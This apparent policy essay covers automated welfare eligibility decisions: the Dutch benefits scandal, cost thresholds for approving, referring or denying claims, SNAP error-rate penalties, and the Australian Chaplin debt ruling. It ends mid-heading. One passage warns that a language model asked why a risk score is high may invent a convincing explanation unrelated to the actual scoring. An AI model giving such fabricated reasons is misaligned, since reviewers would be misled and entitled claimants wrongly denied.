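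A second inquiry, which covered fraud policy and public services more widely, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. According to a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2024), the inquiry committee found that using data to fight fraud had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. The committee also concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Another member of parliament, Stultiens (2024), repeated this warning in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA)*. The warning is plausible because removing a citizenship field from a model does not change how an agency treats a missing signature.

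### Compensation, and who counts as a victim

By December 31, 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025 (22e VGR)* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Every recognised parent is due at least €30,000. About 60% of the parents received only that minimum, and the average award is about €40,400. The calculation includes damages of 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, and €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted.

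The state had paid just over €1.7 billion of this basic compensation by the end of 2025. The whole recovery operation, which also covers debt relief and support for families, had cost about €6.9 billion by then and has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

Many parents are still waiting for compensation. By March 2026, about 19,000 had claimed for further losses, and about 3,300 of these claims had been settled. Judges had given the recovery agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. A newer settlement route sped up in the first half of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.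 But in September 2026, a foundation that handles part of the work was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The number of recognised victims may also be too high. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 compensated parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had recognised these parents because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefits without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned early on that many of them had received letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records of those letters were accurate. According to the sources, the responsible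 politicians had blocked staff from using the records. The ministry replied that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It had assumed the records were incomplete and decided to believe the parents. It will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

The recovery operation treated a missing letter as proof against the tax authority, even though it could have looked for the letter. The tax authority had made a similar mistake when it treated a missing document as proof against the parent. The later mistake did far less harm to the people it concerned, though NRC's reporting suggests that it delayed help for others. The figure of 20,000 should also be read with some caution, because a letter shows that a parent was warned, but a parent with plenty of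 warning could still lose a year's benefit over €120.

### What a reviewer needed to see

A high risk score only justifies reviewing an application. Suppose 5% of all applications contain a serious error, but 25% of the high-scoring ones do. The model then helps staff choose which applications to review, but three-quarters of the parents it selects have made no serious error. Staff have to read the contracts and payment records to find out which parents those are.

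An AI agent could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives Rosa's file 90 points out of 100, mainly because of the wage record from the employer she says she has left. If an agent treats the score and the record as two separate signs that she still works there, it counts the record twice. The date of the employer's last payment to her would help settle the question, but the score does not include it.

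To disagree with a risk score, a Dutch reviewer would have needed to know which factors had raised it and by how much. She could then have ignored the points for citizenship, or seen that a benefit was large because several children were in full-time care. She also needed to know the specific doubt, such as an unsigned page or €120 missing in March. With it, she needed the parent's explanation and the effect on the correct benefit. Knowing how often similar flags had been wrong would also have helped. The parent needed to know the specific doubt too, because she was the most likely to have any missing page.

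The recovery operation offers some evidence that a more detailed review can change the decision. Each parent received a quick first check, then a detailed review that used more information and gave more weight to the parent's account. The detailed review recognised 14,805 parents as victims whom the first check had not, about a third of all recognised victims. Some of them may have been recognised because of the generous rule about missing letters, so the figure may overstate how many victims the quick check missed.

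A language model could assemble most of this material quickly. It could find the unsigned page, calculate what the shortfall was worth and draft a question to the parent. But if someone asks it why a score is high, it may write a convincing explanation unrelated to how the scoring model produced the score. Since people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, an invented reason could be worse than none. The agent should take its reasons from the scoring model and tie any doubt to a particular document, date or amount. If it can't do that, it has no grounds for stopping a payment.

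Better information would not have been enough in the Dutch case. A reviewer who knew that only €120 was missing would still have worked under a policy of reclaiming the full €11,520, and for an organisation that had to recover the cost of its investigations.

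## Weighing wrongful denials against wrongful payments

The Dutch policy of reclaiming a whole year's benefit because of €120 makes sense only if losing public money is much worse than taking money from a family that is entitled to it. Any rule for uncertain cases involves a similar judgement, because an agent that can't settle a case will sometimes be wrong whatever it does. It may refuse, cut or end a benefit someone is entitled to (a wrongful denial), or pay someone who isn't entitled (a wrongful payment). If an agency puts a figure on the harm from each kind of mistake, and on the burden of having an eligibility worker decide instead, it can calculate how sure the agent should be before acting.

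### What each mistake costs

The household suffers most of the harm from a wrongful denial. Someone who loses $300 a month may buy less food, fall behind on rent or borrow at high interest. A parent who loses help with childcare may have to turn down shifts. The household also has to find out what went wrong, collect documents and appeal. Children whose families lose SNAP also lose automatic enrollment in free school meals, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The agency has more work too, since it must hear the appeal or process a second application.

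Taxpayers bear the cost of a wrongful payment at first, but the household can end up paying. SNAP households usually have to repay overpayments even when the state made the mistake. State errors accounted for more than half of the dollars overpaid in fiscal 2023, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. A household that receives $300 a month for a year when the correct benefit was $200 owes $1,200. If the state takes back 10% of the $200 benefit each month, repayment will take five years. If wrongful payments happen often, voters may also lose trust in the program, which could eventually hurt the people who depend on it.

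Delay also harms entitled households, because back pay arrives after they have skipped meals or borrowed money. If the agency keeps paying while it checks whether to end a benefit, the agency bears the cost of the delay instead.

The financial loss from a wrong decision is the easiest part to correct. An agency can pay benefits it wrongly denied, and it can recover an overpayment if the household has money to repay it. But a late payment does not reverse an eviction or undo a child's hunger. Some households also never get all the money they were owed, because SNAP benefits can be restored for at most twelve months.

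Wrongful payments are also much easier to measure. USDA (2026) put SNAP overpayments and underpayments in fiscal 2025 at $10.1 billion. The official measure of wrongful denials is a percentage of decisions, so it doesn't show how much money households lost or how much hunger or debt followed. Bergh and Rosenbaum describe those harms but do not estimate their size.

The Dutch compensation rules come closer to putting a monetary value on wrongful denials. Under their formula, a parent who lost €300 a month for six months would be due €950 in damages, but in practice would receive the €30,000 minimum. Both figures are policy choices, and the gap between them suggests that nobody knows much about what the right amount is.

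The case for treating a wrongful denial of $300 as worse than a wrongful payment of $300 is that the money matters far more to a family without savings than to millions of taxpayers sharing the loss. The family may also suffer harm that later payments cannot repair. If a dollar mattered equally to everyone, the two mistakes would be about equally bad, because each shifts the same amount between the household and the treasury. The case for weighting denials more heavily is therefore strong for food or rent money, and weaker for a small top-up to a household just under the income limit.

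### From costs to thresholds

Let p be the probability that the person is entitled, given the evidence in the file. Let D be the loss from a wrongful denial, A the loss from a wrongful payment, and r the loss from a referral, including the worker's time and the delay. Only the ratios matter, since doubling all three would not change any decision.

Suppose first that the agent has to approve or deny. If it approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × A. If it denies, the expected loss is p × D. Approving is at least as good when (1 − p) × A ≤ p × D, which rearranges to p ≥ A/(A + D).

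For illustration, if D = 1,000 and A = 250, a wrongful denial is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the threshold is 250/1,250, or 0.20. Suppose 100 claimants each have a 20% chance of being entitled. Approving all of them produces about 80 wrongful payments, while denying all of them produces about 20 wrongful denials. The total harm is about 20,000 in either case.

Referral gives the agent a way to avoid both. Assume for now that the worker always decides correctly, so a referral costs r and nothing more. The agent should refer whenever r is lower than the expected cost of both approving and denying. This gives two thresholds:

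- approve if p is at least 1 − r/A
- deny if p is at most r/D
- refer if p is in between.

With r = 50, the agent approves applicants whose probability of being eligible is at least 0.80, denies those at 0.05 or below, and refers the rest. Suppose it estimates Rosa's probability at 0.6, because her explanation is plausible but the wage database contradicts it. Approving her has an expected cost of 0.4 × 250, or 100. Denying her has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1,000, or 600. Referring her costs 50, so the agent should refer her.

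The idea of a reject option comes from pattern recognition, where Chow published the best-known rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the two-category version, which assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake and a loss of c to declining to classify. The system therefore picks a category only when that category's probability is above 1 − c. Putting A = D = 1 and r = c into the formulas above gives the same rule. The system only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, it makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

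Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. An agent that wrongly estimated p at 0.95 for Rosa would pay her without further review, and one that estimated it at 0.04 would deny her. The thresholds therefore work well only when the agent estimates p accurately.

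When the agent can refer cases, the approval threshold doesn't depend on D, and the denial threshold doesn't depend on A. If an agency decides that wrongful denials are ten times worse than it had thought, the agent still approves the same people. The denial threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005, so the agent refers some people it would previously have denied. An agency that puts more weight on avoiding wrongful denials therefore needs more staff to review cases.

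As referrals become more expensive, the range of cases worth referring narrows. At r = 200, the approval threshold (1 − 200/250) and the denial threshold (200/1,000) are both 0.20, so the range disappears and the agent uses the same rule as when it can only approve or deny. In general, the range disappears when r reaches AD/(A + D).

A long queue can raise r, just as expensive staff can. Waiting for a first payment harms only people who are entitled to it, so the harm of delay is multiplied by the probability that the claimant is entitled, which is 0.6 for Rosa. Her r of 50 might consist of 20 for the worker's time plus 0.6 × 50 for the delay. If the queue grew until the harm to an entitled person reached 250, her r would rise to 20 + 0.6 × 250, or 170, and the agent would do better to approve her.

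### When reviewers make mistakes too

Eligibility workers also get cases wrong. Let e be the chance that a worker makes the wrong decision, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whether or not the person is entitled. A referral then costs r + e × [p × D + (1 − p) × A].

If e is 10%, referring Rosa costs 50 + 0.1 × (600 + 100), or 120. Approving her still costs 100, so approval is now the better choice. The switch comes at an error rate of about 7%. The general thresholds become:

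- approve if p is at least [(1 − e)A − r] / [(1 − e)A + eD]
- deny if p is at most [r + eA] / [(1 − e)D + eA].

| Cost of referral (r) | Worker error rate (e) | Deny at or below | Approve at or above | Rosa (p = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 | Refer |
| 150 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.40 | Approve |
| 200 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 50 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.54 | Approve |

An agency would have to measure e on the kind of case it refers, which is probably harder than average. Published error rates don't give e directly. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits in fiscal 2023 were inaccurate. That rate covers only negative decisions, whereas e is the share of all referred cases that workers get wrong. If 600 of 1,000 claims like Rosa's are valid and workers are wrong 10% of the time, they deny 60 people who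 are entitled and 360 who are not, so about 14% of their denials are wrong.

The result depends on what the worker can do. If she only rereads the same file, she may be barely more accurate than the agent, so the referral would mostly add delay. If she interviews Rosa and calls the employer, e could be far below 7%.

### Who sets the costs, and whether anyone should

An agency under pressure to save money has a reason to assign a high figure to the harm of a wrongful payment and a low one to the harm of a wrongful denial. Since these are value judgements, elected officials should probably make them in public, with claimants able to object. An agency that refuses to name figures still makes the choice implicitly. If an agent can only approve or deny, and it denies everyone who is less than 90% likely to be entitled, it is acting as though a wrongful payment were nine times as bad as a wrongful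 denial.

People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on the figures. With r = 50 and accurate workers, referral is the best choice for Rosa whenever D is above about 83 and A is above 125, so someone who sets D at 500 and someone who sets it at 5,000 would both refer her. They would disagree about a claimant at p = 0.05, because only the first would deny the claim.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that these costs are usually unknown in practice, and describes a method that limits how often the system declines to decide in each category. An agency could set these limits based on how many cases its staff can review. But staffing would then determine who gets a careful decision, and an office that lost half its workers would let the agent deny more people without human review.

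A more basic objection is that legal rights should not have a price. If Rosa meets the program's conditions, the agency owes her $300, however inconvenient that is. The formulas are compatible with this because they apply only while nobody knows whether she meets them. The objection is stronger when the chance of entitlement is low. If the agent denies 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of being entitled, it wrongs about 50 of them, and under the formulas this is no worse than paying for 1,000 referrals. An agency can reasonably reject that trade and forbid the agent to deny anyone on a probability alone, which legal limits on denial often require anyway.

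The source of the probability also matters. The Dutch tax authority investigated every Ghanaian applicant because of suspicions about a few. Even if a low p based on an applicant's nationality is accurate for the group, it is no reason to refuse her. The formulas give the same answer for a given p whether it comes from her own payslips or from statistics about people like her, so the agency has to decide separately which evidence the agent may use.

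A successful false claim may encourage others and damage trust in the program, so an agency might raise A from 250 to 1,000 where it has evidence of deceit. With r = 50, this raises the approval threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 but leaves the denial threshold at 0.05, so the agent sends more claims to a worker but doesn't deny any more than before. People might also learn which claims the agent approves without review and start submitting false claims of that kind. Random checks on approved claims would help to catch this without denying everyone whose case is in doubt.

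An agency also needs evidence of intent before it raises A, and a payment error is not evidence of intent. USDA (2025) states that SNAP's payment error rate is not a measure of fraud. The Trump administration has nonetheless described these errors as fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

### How SNAP prices the two mistakes

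To calculate SNAP's payment error rate, reviewers sample households that receive benefits each month and check the amounts. In fiscal 2025 the national rate was 10.62% of benefit money, which Bergh and Rosenbaum split into 9.28% overpayments and 1.33% underpayments. Small errors don't count, and USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) gives the cutoff for that year as $57 a month.

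Wrongful denials don't count toward the payment error rate. Suppose a household should get $260 a month. If the state pays it $200, the $60 shortfall counts as an error. If the state wrongly turns the household away, the household loses the full $260, but the error rate does not change. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero.

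A state that cared only about this rate would in effect set D at zero. The threshold A/(A + D) would then be 1, so the state would approve only claims certain to be valid. An agent built only to lower this rate would deny Rosa, because approving her has an expected cost of 100 and denying her has an expected cost of zero. In practice, states must also consider legal duties, appeals and voters. But they are now buying AI tools to flag payment errors, as Blake reports, and a high rate will soon cost them a lot of money.

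The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law will require most states to pay part of it from October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, and for the first year a state can use its rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts the states in each cost-share bracket based on their fiscal 2025 rates.

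| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States, on fiscal 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | Postponed to at least fiscal 2029 | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that states will pay roughly $9 billion in the first year, including $1.9 billion from California. The amount owed jumps sharply between brackets, so a state that issues $1 billion in benefits would save $50 million a year by lowering its rate from 8.1% to 7.9%. The postponement for the worst performers can also penalize improvement. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may owe about $100 million for fiscal 2028, but it would owe nothing that year if it had made no progress.

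States do not have to pay a share of benefits when their case and procedural error rate is high. This rate covers decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits. It was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) lists an official rate of 38.34% for fiscal 2025. It also lists a rate of 36.37% for October 2025 to February 2026, based on states' own reports, down from 40.82% a year earlier.

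These figures show the share of negative decisions that had errors, and a correct denial counts as an error if the notice was unclear or late. They therefore don't mean that states wrongly turned away four in ten eligible people, although FRAC reads them that way. In fiscal 2023 the overall rate was 44.5%, but only 17% of the decisions were wrong in substance. About 22% had a faulty notice, and in 13% the state acted late. A single case could have several of these problems. An unclear notice can be serious in itself, since someone who can't tell why she lost her benefit may not know what to appeal.

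The rate also misses some people who should have received help. FRAC notes that if an applicant can't reach a worker for the required interview, the state can deny the claim and the denial counts as correct.

### The case for the penalty and the case against it

Supporters of the cost share argue that states had too little reason to be careful with federal money. Terryberry (2025), in *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States*, makes this case for the Foundation for Government Accountability, which campaigns for tighter benefit rules. The national payment error rate was 3.66% in fiscal 2014, when only six states were at or above 6%. By fiscal 2024 the rate had roughly tripled, and 42 states were at or above 6%. The 2014 figures suggest that the new target is achievable. Accuracy also helps households, because it prevents underpayments and debts.

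The comparison with 2014 is weaker than it looks, partly because of evidence that Terryberry presents. The Justice Department found in 2017 that at least three states had hidden errors, and USDA could not publish a national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because of data problems, so the 2014 rate may have been too low. The incentive argument is still good, since a state that pays none of the cost of an overpayment has less reason to prevent it.

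Some early evidence points to improvement. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases* (2026) puts the national payment error rate at 9.58% for October 2025 to March 2026, down from 10.56% a year earlier. The newer rate is a better test of the law than the fiscal 2025 rate. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that most of fiscal 2025 came before the law passed.

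Opponents argue that the law rewards states for turning eligible people away. A denial can't raise the payment error rate, and once a state pays 15% of benefits, it saves $45 a month on each household it denies $300 in monthly benefits. States face little pressure to avoid wrongful denials. FRAC notes that states with a case and procedural error rate above the national average must write a corrective plan, but Congress ended bonuses for good performance in 2018. In October 2026 the federal government cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, which makes it harder to hire the workers who could reduce both wrongful denials and wrongful payments.

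Some states' responses fit this concern. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, Arizona apparently denied applicants who couldn't document who lived in their home, even when it had no reason to doubt them, and some applicants reported needing a signed statement that nobody else lived there. The state later reversed the policy. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew twice as often. In APHSA's survey of 39 states, four said they might have to pause or leave SNAP if they couldn't absorb the cost.

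If states were generally reducing payment errors by denying more eligible people, the two error rates should move in opposite directions, as they have in some states.

| | Payment error rate, Oct.–Mar. fiscal 2025 | Same months, fiscal 2026 | Case and procedural error rate, Oct.–Feb. fiscal 2025 | Same months, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8.10% | 5.37% | 32.90% | 68.84% |
| Arizona | 11.75% | 7.91% | 34.69% | 41.67% |
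| Oklahoma | 10.49% | 6.85% | 68.28% | 17.82% |
| United States | 10.56% | 9.58% | 40.82% | 36.37% |

Ohio is a less clear example of the trade-off than it looks. Its official case and procedural error rate for the whole of fiscal 2025 was already 50.21%, so much of the rise probably came before October 2025, and some may have come before the law passed in July. Faulty notices could also explain part of the rise. Oklahoma improved sharply on both measures, so a state can evidently reduce payment errors without making more mistakes in its denials.

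The national figures do not show a general trade-off, but they can't rule one out, because they are rates and the number of denials may have changed. If a state makes 100,000 denials and 17% are wrong, it wrongly denies 17,000 households. If it later makes 150,000 denials and 14% are wrong, its error rate has fallen but it wrongly denies 21,000. The national rate for fiscal 2026 also weights each state by its number of negative decisions in 2025, so a state's weight does not increase if it now denies far more people.

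### Falling caseloads

Critics of the law also point to the decline in SNAP enrollment. More than 37 million people received benefits in March 2026, nearly 5 million fewer than a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). FRAC attributes the drop to states denying eligible people or pushing them away.

Some of it probably comes from that, but we can't tell how much from the total. The same law extended work requirements to more adults and ended eligibility for many immigrants in the country legally, so some people lost benefits because they no longer qualified. States may also have removed people who had never qualified. Arizona, where the caseload fell by more than half in ten months, had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before the new demands for documents began. Long phone queues and backlogs would have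 kept people out even without those demands.

When the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office projected that the cost share alone would lead states to cut or end benefits for about 300,000 people in a typical month, as Bergh and Rosenbaum report in an earlier paper, *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* (2026). That would be about 6% of the fall in participation up to March. The true effect could be much larger, since total participation has fallen faster than the office expected, but nobody can determine it from caseload figures. To find out, a state would have to take a random sample of people who left the program or couldn't get on it and check whether they qualified.

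The same kind of sample could support a charge for wrongful denials. The charge should not be based on the existing case and procedural error rate, because a state could lower that rate considerably by rewriting its notices, without approving any more households. A fairer charge would cover only denials that were wrong in substance, including denials for lack of an interview that the applicant had tried to get.

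## When to approve, ask, refer or deny

Once an agency has decided how bad each mistake is, it must choose what the agent does when a case remains uncertain. The agent could approve the claim, deny it or refer it to an eligibility worker. It could also ask one question or fetch one record, which often settles the case with less work. The best default depends mainly on what the agency is deciding, because someone claiming a benefit has more to prove than someone whose benefit the agency wants to end or take back.

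### The case for each default

Denial protects public money, and it makes the most sense when the claimant holds the evidence. Rosa knows whether she has left her job, as she says, but the agency would struggle to prove that she hasn't. If every doubt favored the claimant, some people would gain by holding documents back. A SNAP denial can also be temporary. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a household that didn't finish its application can often have it reopened if it completes the missing step within 60 days of filing.

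Denial is risky because people often lack proof through no fault of their own. Under the SNAP regulations, a state can't find a household ineligible because someone outside it, such as an employer, ignored a request for verification. Nor does a household lack verification simply because it fits the profile of an error-prone household. If Rosa were claiming SNAP, an agent would break the first rule by denying her because her old employer never replied, and the second by denying her over a high risk score. Wrongful denials are also hard to spot, because someone who gives up leaves no later record showing that she qualified.

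Approval is best for people who can't wait, because a late payment won't buy the food their children need now. If most doubtful claims are valid, an agency that pays them all will help more people than it overpays. The harm comes later, when the agency tries to recover the overpayments. Suppose the agent approves a mother who misread a question about her partner's income, and she is overpaid $300 a month. After a year she owes $3,600, and she may never have known that her claim was in doubt.

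Referral leaves the decision with an official who can interview the claimant, weigh an unusual explanation and answer for the result. But a backlog builds when the agent refers more claims than officials can decide. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week, the agent refers 150 of them, and officials can decide 120. The backlog grows by 30 a week, so after ten weeks 300 people are waiting and a new referral takes two and a half weeks to reach an official. New claimants usually receive nothing while they wait, so a slow referral affects them as a temporary denial would.

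If a phone call or a record settled a third of those 150 cases before referral, the workers would receive 100 a week and could keep up. Asking can also lower the expected cost of a single case. On the scale used earlier, referring Rosa costs 50. Suppose a letter to her old employer costs 10 and has a 70% chance of settling the matter. The agent refers her if the letter fails, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 25.

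The agent should first calculate the result under each version of the facts that the evidence allows, to see whether the answer would matter. If Rosa has left the old job, her income is $1,500 and she qualifies. If she still has it, she is over the $2,000 limit whether the $2,400 replaces the $1,500 or adds to it. So the agent needs to know only whether the job ended. Asking the old employer "When did you last pay her?" would settle that. A general request for "proof of income" might not, because Rosa could reasonably send payslips from her current job.

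Where possible, the agent should find the missing fact itself before giving the household more work. Under Colorado's guidance, staff try checking databases, asking other people who might know, and contacting the household informally before they send a formal request. The agent should take care when writing to employers, because under the SNAP regulations agencies are to avoid revealing that someone has applied or suggesting that she is suspected of wrongdoing. In a letter to Rosa's employer, the agent should ask for her dates of employment without giving the reason.

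Some questions can wait until the next review. The Missouri Department of Social Services lets staff note certain older, unclear information in the file and ask about it then. This avoids sending the household a letter, although an overpayment could grow in the meantime.

An agent should ask for everything it needs in one message, and try another route or refer the case if it gets no reply. Each SNAP request for proof must give the household at least 10 days, so an agent that asks for three documents one at a time can use up the whole 30-day limit. In Colorado, a household that misses the deadline on a formal request loses SNAP at the end of that month, so an unanswered request can have the same effect as a denial.

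### Who has to prove what

The claimant bears most of the burden of proof on a new claim, because she is asking for money she doesn't yet receive and usually knows the facts best. If nobody can establish that she qualifies, she normally loses. The agency's duty to help her makes this fairer, because otherwise the outcome would often depend on how good her employer's paperwork was.

At renewal, the burden of proof falls partly on the household and partly on the agency. The award has an end date, so the household has to apply again. But the agency has already accepted most of the facts, which is presumably why SNAP rules bar it from rechecking income that has barely changed. Treating every renewal as a new claim would make people prove the same things each time, and some would lose benefits only because they had misplaced a letter.

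An agency that wants to end a benefit partway through an award should have to show a reason, because it is the one proposing a change. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025) quotes a 1984 ruling by Justice Woodward on this point. A tribunal might be unable to decide whether a man on a disability pension is permanently unable to work. He keeps the pension if the question is whether to cancel it because circumstances have changed, but if new evidence raises the question of whether he should ever have received it, the doubt means he has not shown he was entitled.

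American practice gives less protection than Woodward's first answer, because a SNAP household can lose its benefit by not replying to a letter about an unverified wage record. Agencies face a stricter rule when a database shows that another state once disqualified someone from the program. The agency must confirm that record with the person or the other state before sending a notice, and the other state must remove the record if it can't support it.

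A debt should be hardest to establish, because the agency has to show both that it overpaid and by how much. Under Woodward's second answer, however, an agency reopening an old award can say that it is only asking whether it should have paid in the first place. The claimant would then have to prove her entitlement again, with fewer documents.

No single default works for all four decisions. Denying whenever there is doubt is defensible for some new claims, but applying that rule to old payments produces something close to Robodebt. Favoring the person whenever there is doubt works well for debts, but it would let new claimants qualify just by stating an income. A better starting point is to leave the money where it is until someone shows a reason to move it. Because this may leave new claimants with nothing to live on, their urgent cases need a separate rule.

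### A debt the courts upheld despite the doubt

Matthew Chaplin's case tested how much uncertainty an agency can tolerate when it claims someone owes a debt. In 2014 and 2015 he worked casual shifts at a grocery store while receiving Youth Allowance, an Australian benefit for students and young people. He had to report his gross pay each fortnight, but he mistakenly reported his pay after tax. The department discovered the mistake from tax data in 2019 and demanded A$911.98, which a tribunal later reduced to A$806.16.

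Nobody disputed how much Chaplin had received, but his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday, while his pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday and his payslips didn't show which days he had worked. For example, he earned A$473.55 in the week of August 4 to 10, 2014, and one benefit fortnight ended on August 6. His shifts could have fallen before that date, after it or both. The store paid him on August 14, so the department proposed to count all of the money in the fortnight that included that day. Chaplin argued that the department couldn't count it at all, because the law assigned income to the fortnight in which he "first earned, derived or received" it, and nobody could tell which fortnight that was.

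The Federal Court rejected Chaplin's appeal by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that he had under-reported his pay for the whole period, so no reasonable official could accept that he was entitled to everything he had received. Ignoring the disputed pay would give him an entitlement that everyone knew was wrong. The majority also pointed out that a new claimant might be in the same position, and that if officials couldn't count her income when she received it, they might assume the worst case or find that they couldn't establish her entitlement at all.

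Justice Kennett disagreed. He wrote that a claimant has to persuade the agency that she qualifies, but the agency must feel "a genuine persuasion (based on probative material)" that it paid too much before it demands money back. Otherwise someone who received the right amount could lose her papers and then owe a debt. The majority answered that officials would not normally reopen an award without a reason to think the information was wrong, and could choose not to demand repayment if useful evidence had probably disappeared. That gives claimants some protection, but only if someone considers whether to demand repayment, a step that an automated process could easily skip.

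Kennett also suggested a way to recover some money without knowing the dates. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400 a fortnight, and someone definitely earned $500 in each of two fortnights, plus $200 that could belong to either. Wherever the $200 falls, it reduces her total benefit by $100, so the agency can prove an overpayment of that amount. Suppose instead that she definitely earned only $300 in each fortnight. The $200 would then reduce her benefit by $50 if it all fell in one fortnight and by nothing if it were split evenly, so the agency couldn't prove any overpayment from it.

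In June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the debt in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*, but for a different reason. It read the rule as requiring officials to use the earliest of the three events that they could establish. They couldn't establish when Chaplin earned the disputed pay, but they knew when he received it. The court added that officials need not make extensive inquiries to apply the rule, and that a recipient can't benefit from having given wrong information. It also said an official who sends a debt notice must reasonably believe, based on the available information and a correct understanding of the law, that the debt exists and that the amount is right.

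The ruling does not justify the method used against Deanna Amato. Chaplin's figures came from weekly payslips, the uncertainty could shift his pay by only one fortnight, and the law supplied a fallback date. The ruling also does not approve everything the department had done in such cases. According to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), from at least 2003 to 2020 the department spread people's pay across more than one fortnight without legal authority, which created many unlawful debts. The Department of Social Services now offers up to A$600 for each eligible debt affected by this practice. Parliament has since changed the rules for counting income, so the ruling covers only periods before December 7, 2020.

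An agent can use this kind of fallback if the law provides one and the underlying amount is known. If the law doesn't provide one, Kennett's method is the safer default for a debt. The agent would calculate the debt in every way the evidence allows and propose no more than the lowest figure.

### Paying before the proof arrives

Several programs already make provisional payments while a fact is still being checked. The clearest example is the fast SNAP service, which covers households with almost no income and those whose monthly income and savings together are less than their rent and utilities. A family with $900 in monthly income, $50 in the bank and $1,000 in rent and utilities would qualify.

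The state must always verify the applicant's identity, though a work badge or a phone call to someone who knows her can be enough. It should also try to check her income and address within the seven days. If it can't, it pays anyway and postpones the remaining checks. Someone who applies by the 15th of the month must supply the missing proof before the second month's benefit, and someone who applies later has until the third month.

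This limits the possible loss. If a household entitled to $300 a month applies on January 20, it receives about $110 for the rest of January and $300 for February. It gets nothing for March until it supplies the proof, so the state risks about $410. A household can use the fast service any number of times, as long as it completed the checks last time or has since qualified in the normal way.

SNAP also pays the part of a benefit that isn't in doubt. If a household claims an expense that would raise its benefit but can't prove it within 30 days, the state normally calculates the benefit without the expense and raises the benefit if the proof arrives. An agent could apply this approach widely. A claimant who is certainly due $200 and might be due $260 should get the $200 now, while the agent asks about the other $60.

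The rules on immigration status are similar. If an applicant has supplied a document and the state has sent it to the federal immigration authorities to check, the state can't delay or deny her benefit over her status while it waits. If the Social Security Administration is investigating whether she has worked long enough to qualify, the state must pay her for up to six months during the investigation.

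Medicaid, the public health coverage program for Americans on low incomes, has two similar rules. Under presumptive eligibility, an approved hospital can enroll a patient temporarily based on what she says about her income and household. The coverage lasts until the state decides her full application, or until the end of the following month if she never files one. Separately, if government records don't confirm the citizenship or immigration status that an otherwise eligible applicant declares, the state generally has to cover her for 90 days while she proves it.

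The cost of these rules depends on how many people paid under them did not qualify. A state could estimate this by following up a sample of provisional payments, but it shouldn't count everyone who failed to send the later proof as ineligible, because some will have found work or moved away. If 20 of 100 households that receive a provisional payment never complete the checks, the state would have to trace those 20 to find out how many were wrongly paid.

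Provisional payment can also leave an honest claimant in debt, so the agency should tell her what is still unproven, when she has to prove it and whether she might have to repay. If the law allows it, the agency could promise not to recover provisional payments from people who gave accurate information.

### The Medicaid work requirement

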